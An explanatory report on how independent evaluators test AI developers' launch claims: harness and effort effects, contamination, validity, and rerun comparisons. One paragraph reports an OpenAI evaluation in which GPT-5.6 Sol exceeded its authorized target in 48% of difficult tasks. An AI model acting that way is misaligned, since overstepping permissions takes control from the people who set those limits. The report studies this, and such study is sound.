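# Independent evaluation of the capability claims AI developers make at launch

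## What a launch claim says and what it takes to test one

When a company releases a new AI model, it usually publishes an announcement that ranks the model against its rivals. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra and called it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". ("Aligned" means, roughly, that a model does what people intend and keeps within the limits they set.) This is a launch claim, a statement a developer makes at release about what its model can do. Businesses choose models partly based on such claims.

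Most of the evidence for launch claims comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the EU's AI Act also refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. In an independent evaluation, someone other than the developer checks the claim, and how hard that is depends on how much the developer has claimed.

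### Four strengths of claim

The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and a forum post, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, contain claims of four strengths:

1. A score on a named test. Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which sets technical tasks at a computer's command line.
2. The highest score on that test. OpenAI calls Astra "state-of-the-art" on Terminal-Bench 4.0.
3. Leadership in a field. Astra is "the best model for software engineering to date".
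4. General superiority. Astra is the world's "most intelligent" model.

A single test run can establish the 57.9%. Every stronger claim needs a premise that the run does not supply.

An evaluator can compare two models' scores only if both models were tested under comparable conditions. The most widely quoted number from the Astra launch was part of a comparison that did not meet this requirement. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, and OpenAI's table gives Astra 99.9% on it against 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explained that the two models were tested in different harnesses, meaning the software around a model that supplies prompts, tools, retries and limits during a test. TNW admitted that its own launch coverage had repeated the comparison without this caveat. *OpenAI's GPT-6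 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, gives Astra 62.7% in the standard harness, which was also used for Sol's 7.8%. Astra is still far ahead in that harness, but by 55 points instead of 92.

Evaluators and developers disagree about what makes scores "comparable." ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that this setup discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves as the history grew. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the history, as its own products do, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize now reports results from both kinds of harness, with labels. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government AI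 bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, allows both approaches. Under this guidance, evaluators should always mark answers in the same way, but they may adapt prompts and settings to each model if they want to know the best it can do. Either approach is defensible as long as every model in a comparison is tested under the same one.

The claim about software engineering also depends on the test being representative of the field. Command-line tasks are only part of a programmer's work, and other models win on other coding tests. In OpenAI's own coding table, Astra has the top score in only three of six rows. Because an AI developer can choose a test that its model wins, the choice of test has to be based on what programmers do.

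Testing a claim of general superiority also requires an agreed way of weighting the fields. Suppose model A leads model B by ten points in coding and trails it by ten in health care. A comes out ahead if coding counts for 60% of the total and health care for 40%, but B does if those weights are swapped. Under one published weighting, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Astra scores 61.2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65.7, according to OpenAI's table. Another weighting might put Astra first, so nobody can test the claim until OpenAI says which weighting it means. Some researchers think no such test can work. Raji and colleagues, quoted in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025), call it "dangerous and deceptive" to present any benchmark as general purpose, partly because doing so hides the subjective choices in the data.

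### From prompt to score

Scores on coding benchmarks come from tasks like this invented one. An online shop charges customers twice when they double-click the "Pay" button. The benchmark gives the model the shop's code and a two-sentence bug report, and the model has to fix the bug.

The harness makes a clean copy of the code on an isolated machine, then sends the model a prompt with the bug report and a list of the tools it may use. When the model outputs a command to open a file, the harness opens it and returns the contents. The exchange continues until the model marks the job finished or reaches a limit. A grader then marks the work. In this case, the grader is a set of hidden tests that simulate a double click and check that the shop charges the card once and that ordinary purchases still go through. The evaluator repeats this process over many tasks, often running each one several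 times because a model's output varies between attempts. The score is usually the share of tasks that the model passes.

Now suppose that a model fixes the double-charge bug in 60% of attempts under one set of conditions. The evaluator can get very different results by changing a single choice:

| Choice | What the evaluator does | Chance of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Lets the model run the shop's code, at high effort, with one attempt | 60% |
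| Harness | Lets the model edit the code but not run it | 35% |
| Effort setting | Turns effort down to low | 40% |
| Repeated attempts | Counts a pass if any of four attempts works | 97% |
| Repeated attempts | Counts a pass only if all four attempts work | 13% |
| Grader | Adds a hidden test for an error message that the bug report never mentioned | 15% |

The figures for harness, effort and grader are made up. Those for repeated attempts follow from the 60%, if the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in four attempts is 1 − 0.4⁴, or 97%, and the chance of four successes is 0.6⁴, or 13%. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls these two measures pass@k and pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. A programmer who can check four proposed fixes and keep the good one may care about the 97%, while a shop whose customers expect the model to work every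 time should look at the 13%.

These effects appear in real tests. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real bug reports from public software projects. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs benchmarks itself, reports that switching the harness alone made a difference of up to 11% on it for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. Allowing more attempts can raise even a very strong model's score. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering software, at the first attempt and 99.2% within four.

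The effort setting controls how much computation a model uses on a task before it answers. In ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum. Surprisingly, it scored 35.2% with effort set to none. In the harness built around OpenAI's features, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, so how much effort matters can depend on the harness. OpenAI notes that its launch table reports the highest score at any effort setting. A customer who runs the model at lower effort may get worse results. Picking the best of several noisy results also raises a score slightly, even where effort makes no difference.

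Graders can also fail because of simple bugs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. An Anthropic researcher found, among other faults, that the grader had rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed the bugs and moved to a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. Because Anthropic made both changes, these figures don't show how much of the rise came from better grading. For qualities a program can't judge, such as whether a fix is easy to read, evaluators often use a model grader, a language model that marks another model's answers. Anthropic advises calibrating such graders closely against human experts.

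Hardware can also affect scores. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with different amounts of memory and processing power. The model scored 6 points higher with the most generous setup than with the strictest. Anthropic concluded that leads under 3 points deserve skepticism until evaluators have documented and matched the setups. Astra's 2.1-point lead over Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is small enough to raise the question of whether hardware contributed, though this newer version's sensitivity to hardware may differ.

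### Who ran the test, and what the model had already seen

A self-reported score is a benchmark result that the model's own developer produces and publishes. In an independent rerun, someone else runs the same benchmark on the same model. Epoch AI compared the two kinds of result on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and found that most developers' scores agreed closely with its own. This eases the concern that developers inflate their scores, but GPQA is multiple choice and leaves an evaluator few decisions to make. Coding and computer-use tests leave many more, and there are no settled rules for them. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent evaluation practices were "only beginning to emerge".

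A rerun does not correct for contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. If the double-charge bug and its fix were on a public website when the developer collected that data, the model may have memorized the fix and would reproduce it just as well for an outside evaluator. Auditors have found contamination in well-known benchmarks.

One remedy is to write new questions. OpenAI worried that Astra might have already seen the old software flaws in ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, so it built a second version using flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the new one. Memory may not explain the whole drop. OpenAI warns that some of the newer flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules, and the new tasks may also be harder. Still, the 39.0% is better evidence of how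 well Astra can exploit flaws it has not seen before.

The other remedy is a private test set, whose questions the evaluator withholds from the public so that developers cannot train models on them. ARC Prize scored Astra on a "Semi-Private" set, separate from the games that anyone can play online. NIST (2026) has started a program that tests volunteers' models on blind data in a closed environment. However, outsiders cannot check private questions for mistakes, and the evaluator usually has to send the questions to the developer's own servers, where the model runs. Epoch AI notes that evaluators with private questions may avoid developers' own services because these often give weaker data-security guarantees than third-party ones.

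### Whether the score supports the claim

A score may be accurate and free of contamination and still be poor evidence for the claim at the top of the announcement. Researchers call this a problem of validity, a term from psychological and educational testing for the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular reading of a test score. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a guide for policymakers published by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), gives a procedure for assessing validity. The reader first decides whether the claim concerns a criterion, which can be measured directly (the share of sums a model gets right), or a construct, which cannot (intelligence). The reader then states the claim exactly, and finally checks whether the evidence supports it. The guide distinguishes five types of validity for that last step.

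Content validity means that a set of tests covers the range of work a claim describes. To test OpenAI's claim that Astra is the best model for software engineering, the set would need to include reviewing colleagues' code and maintaining old systems as well as fixing bugs.

A test has criterion validity if its results agree with an already validated standard. A week after the launch, OpenAI called Astra "the world's best model for complex work" on *GPT‑6 Astra*, a page for business customers. Workplace benchmarks would support this claim better if someone had shown that experienced managers more often accept work from models with higher scores.

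Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability people take it to measure. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it cited an 87% score on GPQA as its evidence of "graduate level reasoning". *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, a talk by a co-author of the Stanford guide, analyzes this example. GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and experts with PhDs get about 65% of them right. According to the guide, a high score shows that a model can answer questions of this sort, but extending the result to other sciences or to open-ended questions requires more evidence, and the claim about general reasoning is largely unsupported.

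Sometimes a test measures the wrong thing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) cites an analysis of BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, in which scores tracked models' reasoning more closely than their bias. A test with weak construct validity can still be useful. Salaudeen and colleagues argue in their longer paper that success on Mathematical Olympiad problems is little evidence of human-level reasoning but reasonable evidence that a model can do textbook linear algebra. They add that methods that improve results on several benchmarks have also tended to help on new tasks.

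External validity is how well a result carries over to other settings. OpenAI calls Astra "the world's best computer use model", and part of its evidence is a 72.6% score on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate ordinary software. The score comes from a subset of tasks that work without internet access. Customers will mostly use Astra on live websites, where pages change and connections fail.

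The last type, consequential validity, concerns what happens when people interpret and use a result. At the briefing for the Astra launch, OpenAI's Greg Brockman told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). ARC Prize defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A near-perfect score on a benchmark with "AGI" in its name may also lead people to conclude that AGI has arrived, and a government or an investor might act on that conclusion. The Stanford guide recommends that benchmark makers publish clear guidance on how to read their results. ARC Prize did this when it called Astra's result a major milestone but wrote that it was not claiming the model is AGI.

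## What developers offer as proof in their announcements

In its August 2025 announcement of GPT-5, OpenAI claimed gains in coding, health care and writing, and supported each claim differently.

The coding claim rested mainly on a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real bug reports. Two days earlier, Anthropic had reported 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1. OpenAI disclosed that it had run only the 477 of 500 problems that it had validated on its own systems. If GPT-5 had failed all of the other 23, it would have scored about 71%, so the omission could matter more than the gap between the two models.

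For health care, OpenAI reported a record score on HealthBench, a benchmark that grades answers to medical questions against criteria physicians wrote. OpenAI had created the benchmark itself, but had published it three months earlier, so outsiders could repeat the test.

The evidence for writing ability was mainly sample texts. OpenAI printed a poem by GPT-5 next to one by its older model GPT-4o from the same prompt, and explained why GPT-5's was better. Readers could judge the poems themselves, but OpenAI had chosen both the prompt and the poems. Readers can also learn little from two poems about how well a model usually writes or how it compares with other companies' models.

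### Two launches in November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. Both companies claimed leadership in whole fields. The page for Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits Fable with "a new bar in coding, finance, and the sciences". The first heading in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* is "A new standard for professional work", and OpenAI also said it believes Astra is the best model in the world for scientists. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) give these results, among others:

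| Developer | Test | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | FrontierCode 2.0 (are code changes good enough to merge into a real project?) | Fable 5.2 49.1%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1% |
| Anthropic | FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | Fable 5.2 69.9%, GPT-6 Astra 65.5%, Gemini 4 Carbon 61.2% |
| Anthropic | A business automation test | Gemini 4 Carbon 53.9%, Fable 5.2 51.4% |
| OpenAI | Agents' Last Exam (multistep professional work) | GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2, at 5% of the cost |
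| OpenAI | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | GPT-6.2 Astra 9 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI | Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 (legal assignments) | GPT-6.2 Astra's pass rate more than double Fable 5.2's, at about one-sixth of the cost |

Anthropic named its strongest rivals and included a row that it lost to Google. By Franzen's count, either Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, the two new Claude models, leads on 13 of the 15 rows in the full comparison. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and Anthropic reserves Mythos for vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Mythos has the leading scores in cybersecurity and protein design, so most customers cannot use the model that achieved them. Several rows also lack a score for Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google had so far released only to a limited group, so a lead in those rows does not show that Claude outperforms Carbon.

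The coding rows are more useful to an ordinary customer, but the models ran at different effort settings. On FrontierCode 2.0, Fable ran at "Xhigh" and Carbon at "Medium". Carbon might have scored higher with more effort, although Fable scored lower at its maximum setting than at Xhigh. Without a run of each model at several settings, nobody can tell how much of the eight-point gap comes from the models rather than the settings. Anthropic does not follow the ranking in its advice to customers and recommends the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most coding and knowledge work.

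OpenAI made cost a large part of its case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, observes that in most of OpenAI's graphs the best Claude and OpenAI scores are close, but OpenAI's models reach any given score far more cheaply. The two companies charge the same basic prices for Astra and Fable, $8 per million tokens (small pieces of text) of input and $40 per million of output. The difference must therefore come mostly from how many tokens each model uses, which depends heavily on its effort setting. Franzen reports that Fable's average cost per task on FrontierCode 2.0 was $6.72 at High effort and $44.70 at Max. According to Mowshowitz, the first and most extreme graph in OpenAI's announcement appears to show Fable at Max. A customer who runs Fable at High would save much less by switching to Astra.

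OpenAI also disclosed, in a note about Agents' Last Exam, that Fable's results on the public leaderboard exclude nine tasks that fell back to a weaker model because safeguards had stopped Fable from answering. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, describes how this worked for the earlier Fable 5. Anthropic's own apps automatically sent flagged prompts to Claude Opus 4.8. Evaluators who used Anthropic's API got a refusal instead, and could then send the prompt to Opus 4.8 or count the task as a failure.

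This choice can change the score. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, safeguards block nine of them, and Fable solves 50 of the other 91. Its score is 55% if the evaluator leaves out the blocked tasks and 50% if they count as failures. If the weaker model answers those nine and gets four right, the score is 54%. Leaving out the blocked tasks is reasonable for someone who wants to know what Fable can do, but a customer who will use Fable with its safeguards on should prefer one of the other two figures. Nine blocked tasks would have a smaller effect on a longer test, so a reader needs to know how many tasks there were. The reader also needs to know how Astra did on the nine that Fable's score omits.

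Scores reported under the same benchmark name can also come from different tests. Anthropic compared Mythos with OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber on a cybersecurity benchmark called CyScenarioBench, but noted in its system card, the long technical document that accompanies a release, that the two companies had used different tasks.

Outsiders made most of the tests in these announcements. Mowshowitz lists nine benchmarks in OpenAI's graphs and marks only one as internal. Some of the outsiders are AI companies. FrontierCode comes from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, and the legal benchmark is named after Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms. Such companies know the work well and have a reason to measure it carefully. However, a score on an outside test is not independent if the developer runs the test and chooses the settings.

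The choice of tests matters most for the broadest claims. OpenAI's claim about scientists rested largely on Terminal-Bench-Science and the Vals Science Index. The Vals index tests whether a model can make sense of real data from biology and carry out experiments in a simulation. These tasks are relevant but cover a small part of science. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored higher than OpenAI's model on a test of physics reasoning.

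### Demonstrations and testimonials

Anthropic began its announcement with achievements rather than scores. It wrote that during testing before the release, the new models solved two open problems in black hole physics and designed three working electronic devices. They also formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it in a form that a computer can check. OpenAI had filled its September page for GPT-6 Astra with more everyday examples, including a tax form, a circuit board and a search for a pediatrician.

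A demonstration can be excellent evidence that a model can do something. If a proof passes a reliable proof checker, it does not matter that the company publishing it also sells the model. But to support a claim that its model leads the field, a developer would have to give rival models the same problem, with the same time and human help. A reader would also want to know about failed attempts, because one completed tax form does not show whether the model will get the next hundred right.

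Testimonials come from people outside the company, but the developer chooses which ones to print. If 50 customers try a model early and five love it, the announcement can quote only those five. Joe Haddad, an engineer at the web company Vercel, told Anthropic that Fable 5.2 had finished projects in a few days after his team had spent weeks on them with other models. Fable may have benefited from that earlier work. To find out, Vercel would have had to give each model the same project from the same starting point.

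Some testimonials contain measurements. Harvey's head of applied research said GPT-6.2 Astra completed more than three times as many tasks on the company's legal benchmark as GPT-6 Astra, with 34.5% fewer output tokens. This is more informative than general praise, but it leaves out the pass rates. A threefold rise could be from 5% to 15% or from 30% to 90%, and a law firm would treat those results very differently.

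In other quotations, customers report benchmark results. On the business page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI quoted the chief executive of Datacurve, a company that produces coding data for AI developers, on Astra's record of 74% on the DeepSWE v1.1 test. Readers can look for that test and compare other models' scores. A quotation about Devin on the September launch page reports state-of-the-art results on an "internal testing benchmark", which outsiders cannot check in the same way.

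People whom OpenAI did not select were less enthusiastic about GPT-6.2. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that early testers had seen the models get stuck in unproductive loops, stop before finishing a task and give confusing answers, despite impressive benchmark results. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, though it accepted that the models could be more pleasant to use. Mowshowitz also found that most reactions to Astra were negative. These reactions are not a representative sample either, since annoyed users may be quicker to post. Still, they concern problems that a buyer would care about and that a table of top scores can miss. Epoch AI's own trial points the same way: neither Astra nor Fable met its standard for employees on real work tasks, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra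 at real work?*

Franzen suggests that engineering teams track how long a change spends in review on their own projects and how often a person has to redirect the model. Figures like these from every customer who had early access would be much better evidence than the best quotations.

### The tests in 139 releases

Both November launches used FrontierCode 2.0, but many of their other tests differed. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) manually recorded every benchmark mentioned in the main announcements for 139 models that 11 major developers released in 2025. They found 231 different benchmarks. The announcements for 27 of the models mentioned none.

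Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in the announcements of only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in just one release. Only a few were widely used, including GPQA Diamond (the science questions that Epoch AI reran), LiveCodeBench (a coding test) and AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition). For most of the benchmarks, therefore, readers could not use the announcements to compare models from different companies.

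The 63.2% is a share of benchmarks, though, not of reported scores. Suppose ten developers each report results on the same three tests and on two tests that nobody else uses. Of the 23 benchmarks, 20, or 87%, are each used by only one developer. Yet 30 of the 50 reported scores, or 60%, can be compared across all ten developers. Some of the variety also reflects differences between products, because the study covers models that generate images, audio and video as well as text.

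Baack and colleagues sorted the benchmarks into categories by what their creators said they tested, then compared this with the descriptions in the announcements. They found that developers sometimes presented the same benchmark as a test of different abilities. This is again a problem of construct validity, and it most affects categories that sound general. The second most popular category was "general knowledge application", which the researchers call vaguely defined. They read the papers behind its five most popular benchmarks and found that these mostly test science and mathematics, although their creators claim to measure knowledge or reasoning in general. A company that cites such a test as evidence of general intelligence has shown relatively little about its model's ability in law, history or everyday judgment.

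The researchers also looked at where benchmark authors worked. Across the whole set, 43.9% were in industry and 39.0% in academia. For benchmarks published in 2025, the figures were 49.3% and 33.0%. Among the 2025 benchmarks that Western developers cited, industry's share was 64.5%. These figures don't measure how often developers graded themselves on their own tests, because "industry" includes companies, such as Cognition, that do not belong to the developer.

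The study has limits that its authors acknowledge. It covers one year, so it cannot show whether announcements are becoming more or less comparable. It leaves out system cards, where a developer may report results that the announcement omits. One author assigned the benchmarks to categories and the co-authors reviewed the assignments, but nobody repeated the sorting independently. This last limit affects the findings about abilities more than the simple counts.

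Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in announcements serve mainly as "flexible narrative devices" that help companies position themselves in the market. The counts show that the tests are fragmented, but they are weaker evidence of why. A developer might choose an unusual test to advertise its model or because the model does something unusual.

### Rivals' scores and missing settings

The most direct way for a developer to compare its model with rivals under the same benchmark conditions is to run the rival models itself. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined a random sample of 40 of the 64 eligible technical reports for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Developers had rerun the models they compared against under one setup in only eight of the 40. A developer that takes a rival's score from an earlier publication may be comparing two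 test setups as well as two models.

Only one of the 40 reports disclosed the mix of training data, the amount of data and the computation used. The mix matters for launch claims because outsiders can't judge the risk of contamination without some idea of what a model was trained on.

Türkoğlu had two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, code each report separately and support every answer with a quotation. A script checked that each quotation appeared in the report, and a third model, Grok 4.7, settled disagreements. The first two models agreed well on whether a developer had rerun its rivals' models, which makes the figure of eight fairly credible, although the script could not check whether they had interpreted the passages correctly. The sample excludes closed models such as Astra and Fable, so it provides no evidence about how their developers behave.

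*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that gathers benchmark results from many sources and flags missing information. The collection has more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers can rarely check one organization's figure against another's. This is not the share of scores that are self-reported, because that party was not always the developer.

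When more than one organization reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. This looks worse than Epoch AI's finding on GPQA, but the larger collection includes many tests that let evaluators choose more of the settings.

Readers often cannot work out from the published record why two results differ. In 96.5% of cases, reports lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt format or the maximum length of an answer. Reuel and colleagues also compared results that both developers and outside evaluators had reported, and found that the outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the relevant fields and the developers 0.0%. Developers may have recorded the settings somewhere that the system did not collect, but that is little help to someone trying to repeat the test from the published result.

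### The developers' case

Developers have good reasons to change their tests. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It also reported a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 and a perfect score on ExploitBench. A later model could hardly improve on those results, and none of the three tests is among the nine that Mowshowitz lists from OpenAI's launch graphs in November. If developers could use only benchmarks that all their rivals had used for years, they would often report differences of a fraction of a point near the top of the scale.

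New behavior can also call for a new test. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model will exceed its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, run without the safeguards in OpenAI's products, went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases. GPT-6 Astra did so in none. No long-established benchmark could have measured this, and the result is useful evidence that OpenAI improved on its own earlier model. It is much weaker support for OpenAI's claim that Astra is the world's most aligned model, because the comparison includes no other company's models. OpenAI could fix this by letting outsiders run the test on rival models. Developers could also keep reporting some older shared benchmarks until other companies adopt the new tests.

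The other defense is that an announcement is a summary and the details are in the system card, which is partly true for Fable 5.2. Anthropic's card contains the costs at different effort settings and the warning about CyScenarioBench, both of which affect how to interpret the launch table. But system cards exist largely to report on safety. Most of the headings in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) concern biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks, the model's ability to speed up AI research, and the safeguards against misuse. The card has no obvious place to look for how OpenAI obtained its legal score.

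Developers can also correct a system card after a launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on June 9. In it, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 had done best on Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a vending machine business, at the "max" effort setting. Two days later, Anthropic corrected the setting to "high". It also fixed figures in three sections that had labeled Fable's results as Mythos's, and listed all these changes at the front of the document.

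## Repeating the tests outside the company

Readers of that system card had to rely on Anthropic to correct its own mistakes. Once a model is on sale, though, outsiders can check its developer's scores by rerunning the benchmarks. Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, which tests models on tasks with economic value, all do this regularly and sometimes publish results on launch day.

### One procedure for every model

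An outside evaluator's main advantage is that it can treat every model the same way. On its own mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, Epoch AI gives each model the same prompt and lets it run Python code while it works. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* sets a limit of 1 million tokens per problem. If a model reaches 660,000, the harness makes it submit an answer in its next message, so that a long attempt can still score. The answer must be a short Python function and earns either one point or none.

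Artificial Analysis runs all nine tests in its Intelligence Index itself. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, it runs a set of 40 physics questions five times, the 132 coding tasks of FrontierCode 2.0 three times, and a set of 3,000 factual questions once. Repeating a test averages out variation in a model's answers but can't make up for a shortage of tasks. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, so each is worth 1.5 points no matter how often the evaluator repeats it.

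An evaluator that runs every model itself can also avoid comparisons with outdated rivals. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, a July 2024 essay by Chan, describes one such comparison. When Anthropic announced Claude 3 Opus, it compared the model's scores with those OpenAI had published for the original GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI had already released GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which Chan found scores for both. Chan, who had used the models, still thought Claude 3 was slightly better, but Anthropic's comparison was weaker evidence for that than it appeared.

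To publish on launch day, an evaluator needs access before the release, as Artificial Analysis had with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The testing window can be short. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports results at both High and Max effort for two older puzzle benchmarks, but only at High for ARC-AGI-3, because there wasn't time to test more. The developer may also change the model between the test and the release. And an evaluator that hopes for early access next time has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

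### How much inflation Epoch AI could detect

Epoch AI's finding that developers' GPQA scores mostly agree with its own is the best direct evidence that developers report honestly. It covers one model from each of eight developers on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science questions. Epoch AI gives these figures, in percent:

| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Epoch AI's standard error |
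|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Epoch AI divided each difference by the standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in a score. It counted a difference as statistically significant if the result was above about 1.96 or below about −1.96, which would happen by chance 5% of the time. The results furthest from zero were 1.0 for Llama 4 Maverick and −1.0 for Mistral Large, so none of the eight differences was significant.

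However, this is a fairly weak test. Even for Grok 4, which has the smallest standard error, a reported score would have to differ from Epoch AI's by 3.9 points to count as significant. For Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1, the threshold is 6.3. A developer could therefore inflate a score by about 4 points with a good chance that Epoch AI would not notice.

Smaller gains than that can matter in a launch announcement. Chan describes how OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 academic subjects. OpenAI had prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step, but the rival scores came from tests without such prompts. Under the same conditions as its rivals, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which was 0.4 points ahead of Claude 3 Opus at 86.8%. OpenAI disclosed its method in a caption, and both GPT-4o scores were accurate, but the 1.5-point difference between them was larger than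 that lead.

Looking at the models together gives a more sensitive test. Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch AI used one from a third party that the company had endorsed. Of the seven scores that developers reported themselves, six are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference is 1.1 points. Chance could explain both results. If each score were equally likely to fall on either side, at least six of the seven would come out higher about one time in 16, and the standard error of the average is about 1.0 point if the errors are independent. The figures make it unlikely that these developers inflated their scores by much more than 3 points on average, but they can't rule out a smaller bias, such as one from running a test several times and publishing the best result.

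Developers can also raise a score by asking a model each question many times and submitting its most common answer, but Epoch AI found no evidence that they had done this on GPQA. It warns that its comparison includes only one model per developer, released between 2023 and 2025, and that the result may not apply to other benchmarks.

### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

A much larger gap had already appeared on FrontierMath. In December 2024, OpenAI previewed o3, a model that works through problems at length before it answers. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said on a livestream that every model then on offer scored below 2% on FrontierMath. OpenAI was getting over 25% with o3 "in aggressive test-time compute settings", which let the model do a great deal of computation on each problem.

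OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. On April 18, Epoch AI published its own result, which was about 10%.

The two tests differed in several ways. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* points out that the December score came from a prerelease version. ARC Prize had also tested a prerelease version, and said that the public o3 was "a different model tuned for chat/product use" and that every released version used less computation than the one it had tested. gizmotechguru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025) quotes these remarks and also Epoch AI, which said the gap might exist because OpenAI used a more powerful harness, more computation, or a different set of problems. Epoch AI had used 290 problems from a February 2025 version of the benchmark, and OpenAI may have used 180 from a November 2024 version.

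The change in problems alone probably doesn't explain the gap. If the newer set contained all 180 of the older problems, and o3 solved a quarter of those and none of the other 110, it would have solved 45 of 290, or 15.5%, still well above 10%. The version of the model and the amount of computation must account for much of the rest, though nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each contributed.

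BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* and Gülen (2025) both note that the results OpenAI published in December included a lower bound that matched Epoch AI's score. But Chen announced the 25% figure, and anyone who took it to describe the product OpenAI later sold was misled, whatever Chen intended.

A separate controversy concerned who controlled the test. Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set that Epoch AI was still finalizing. For that set, OpenAI would receive 50 problems without their solutions.

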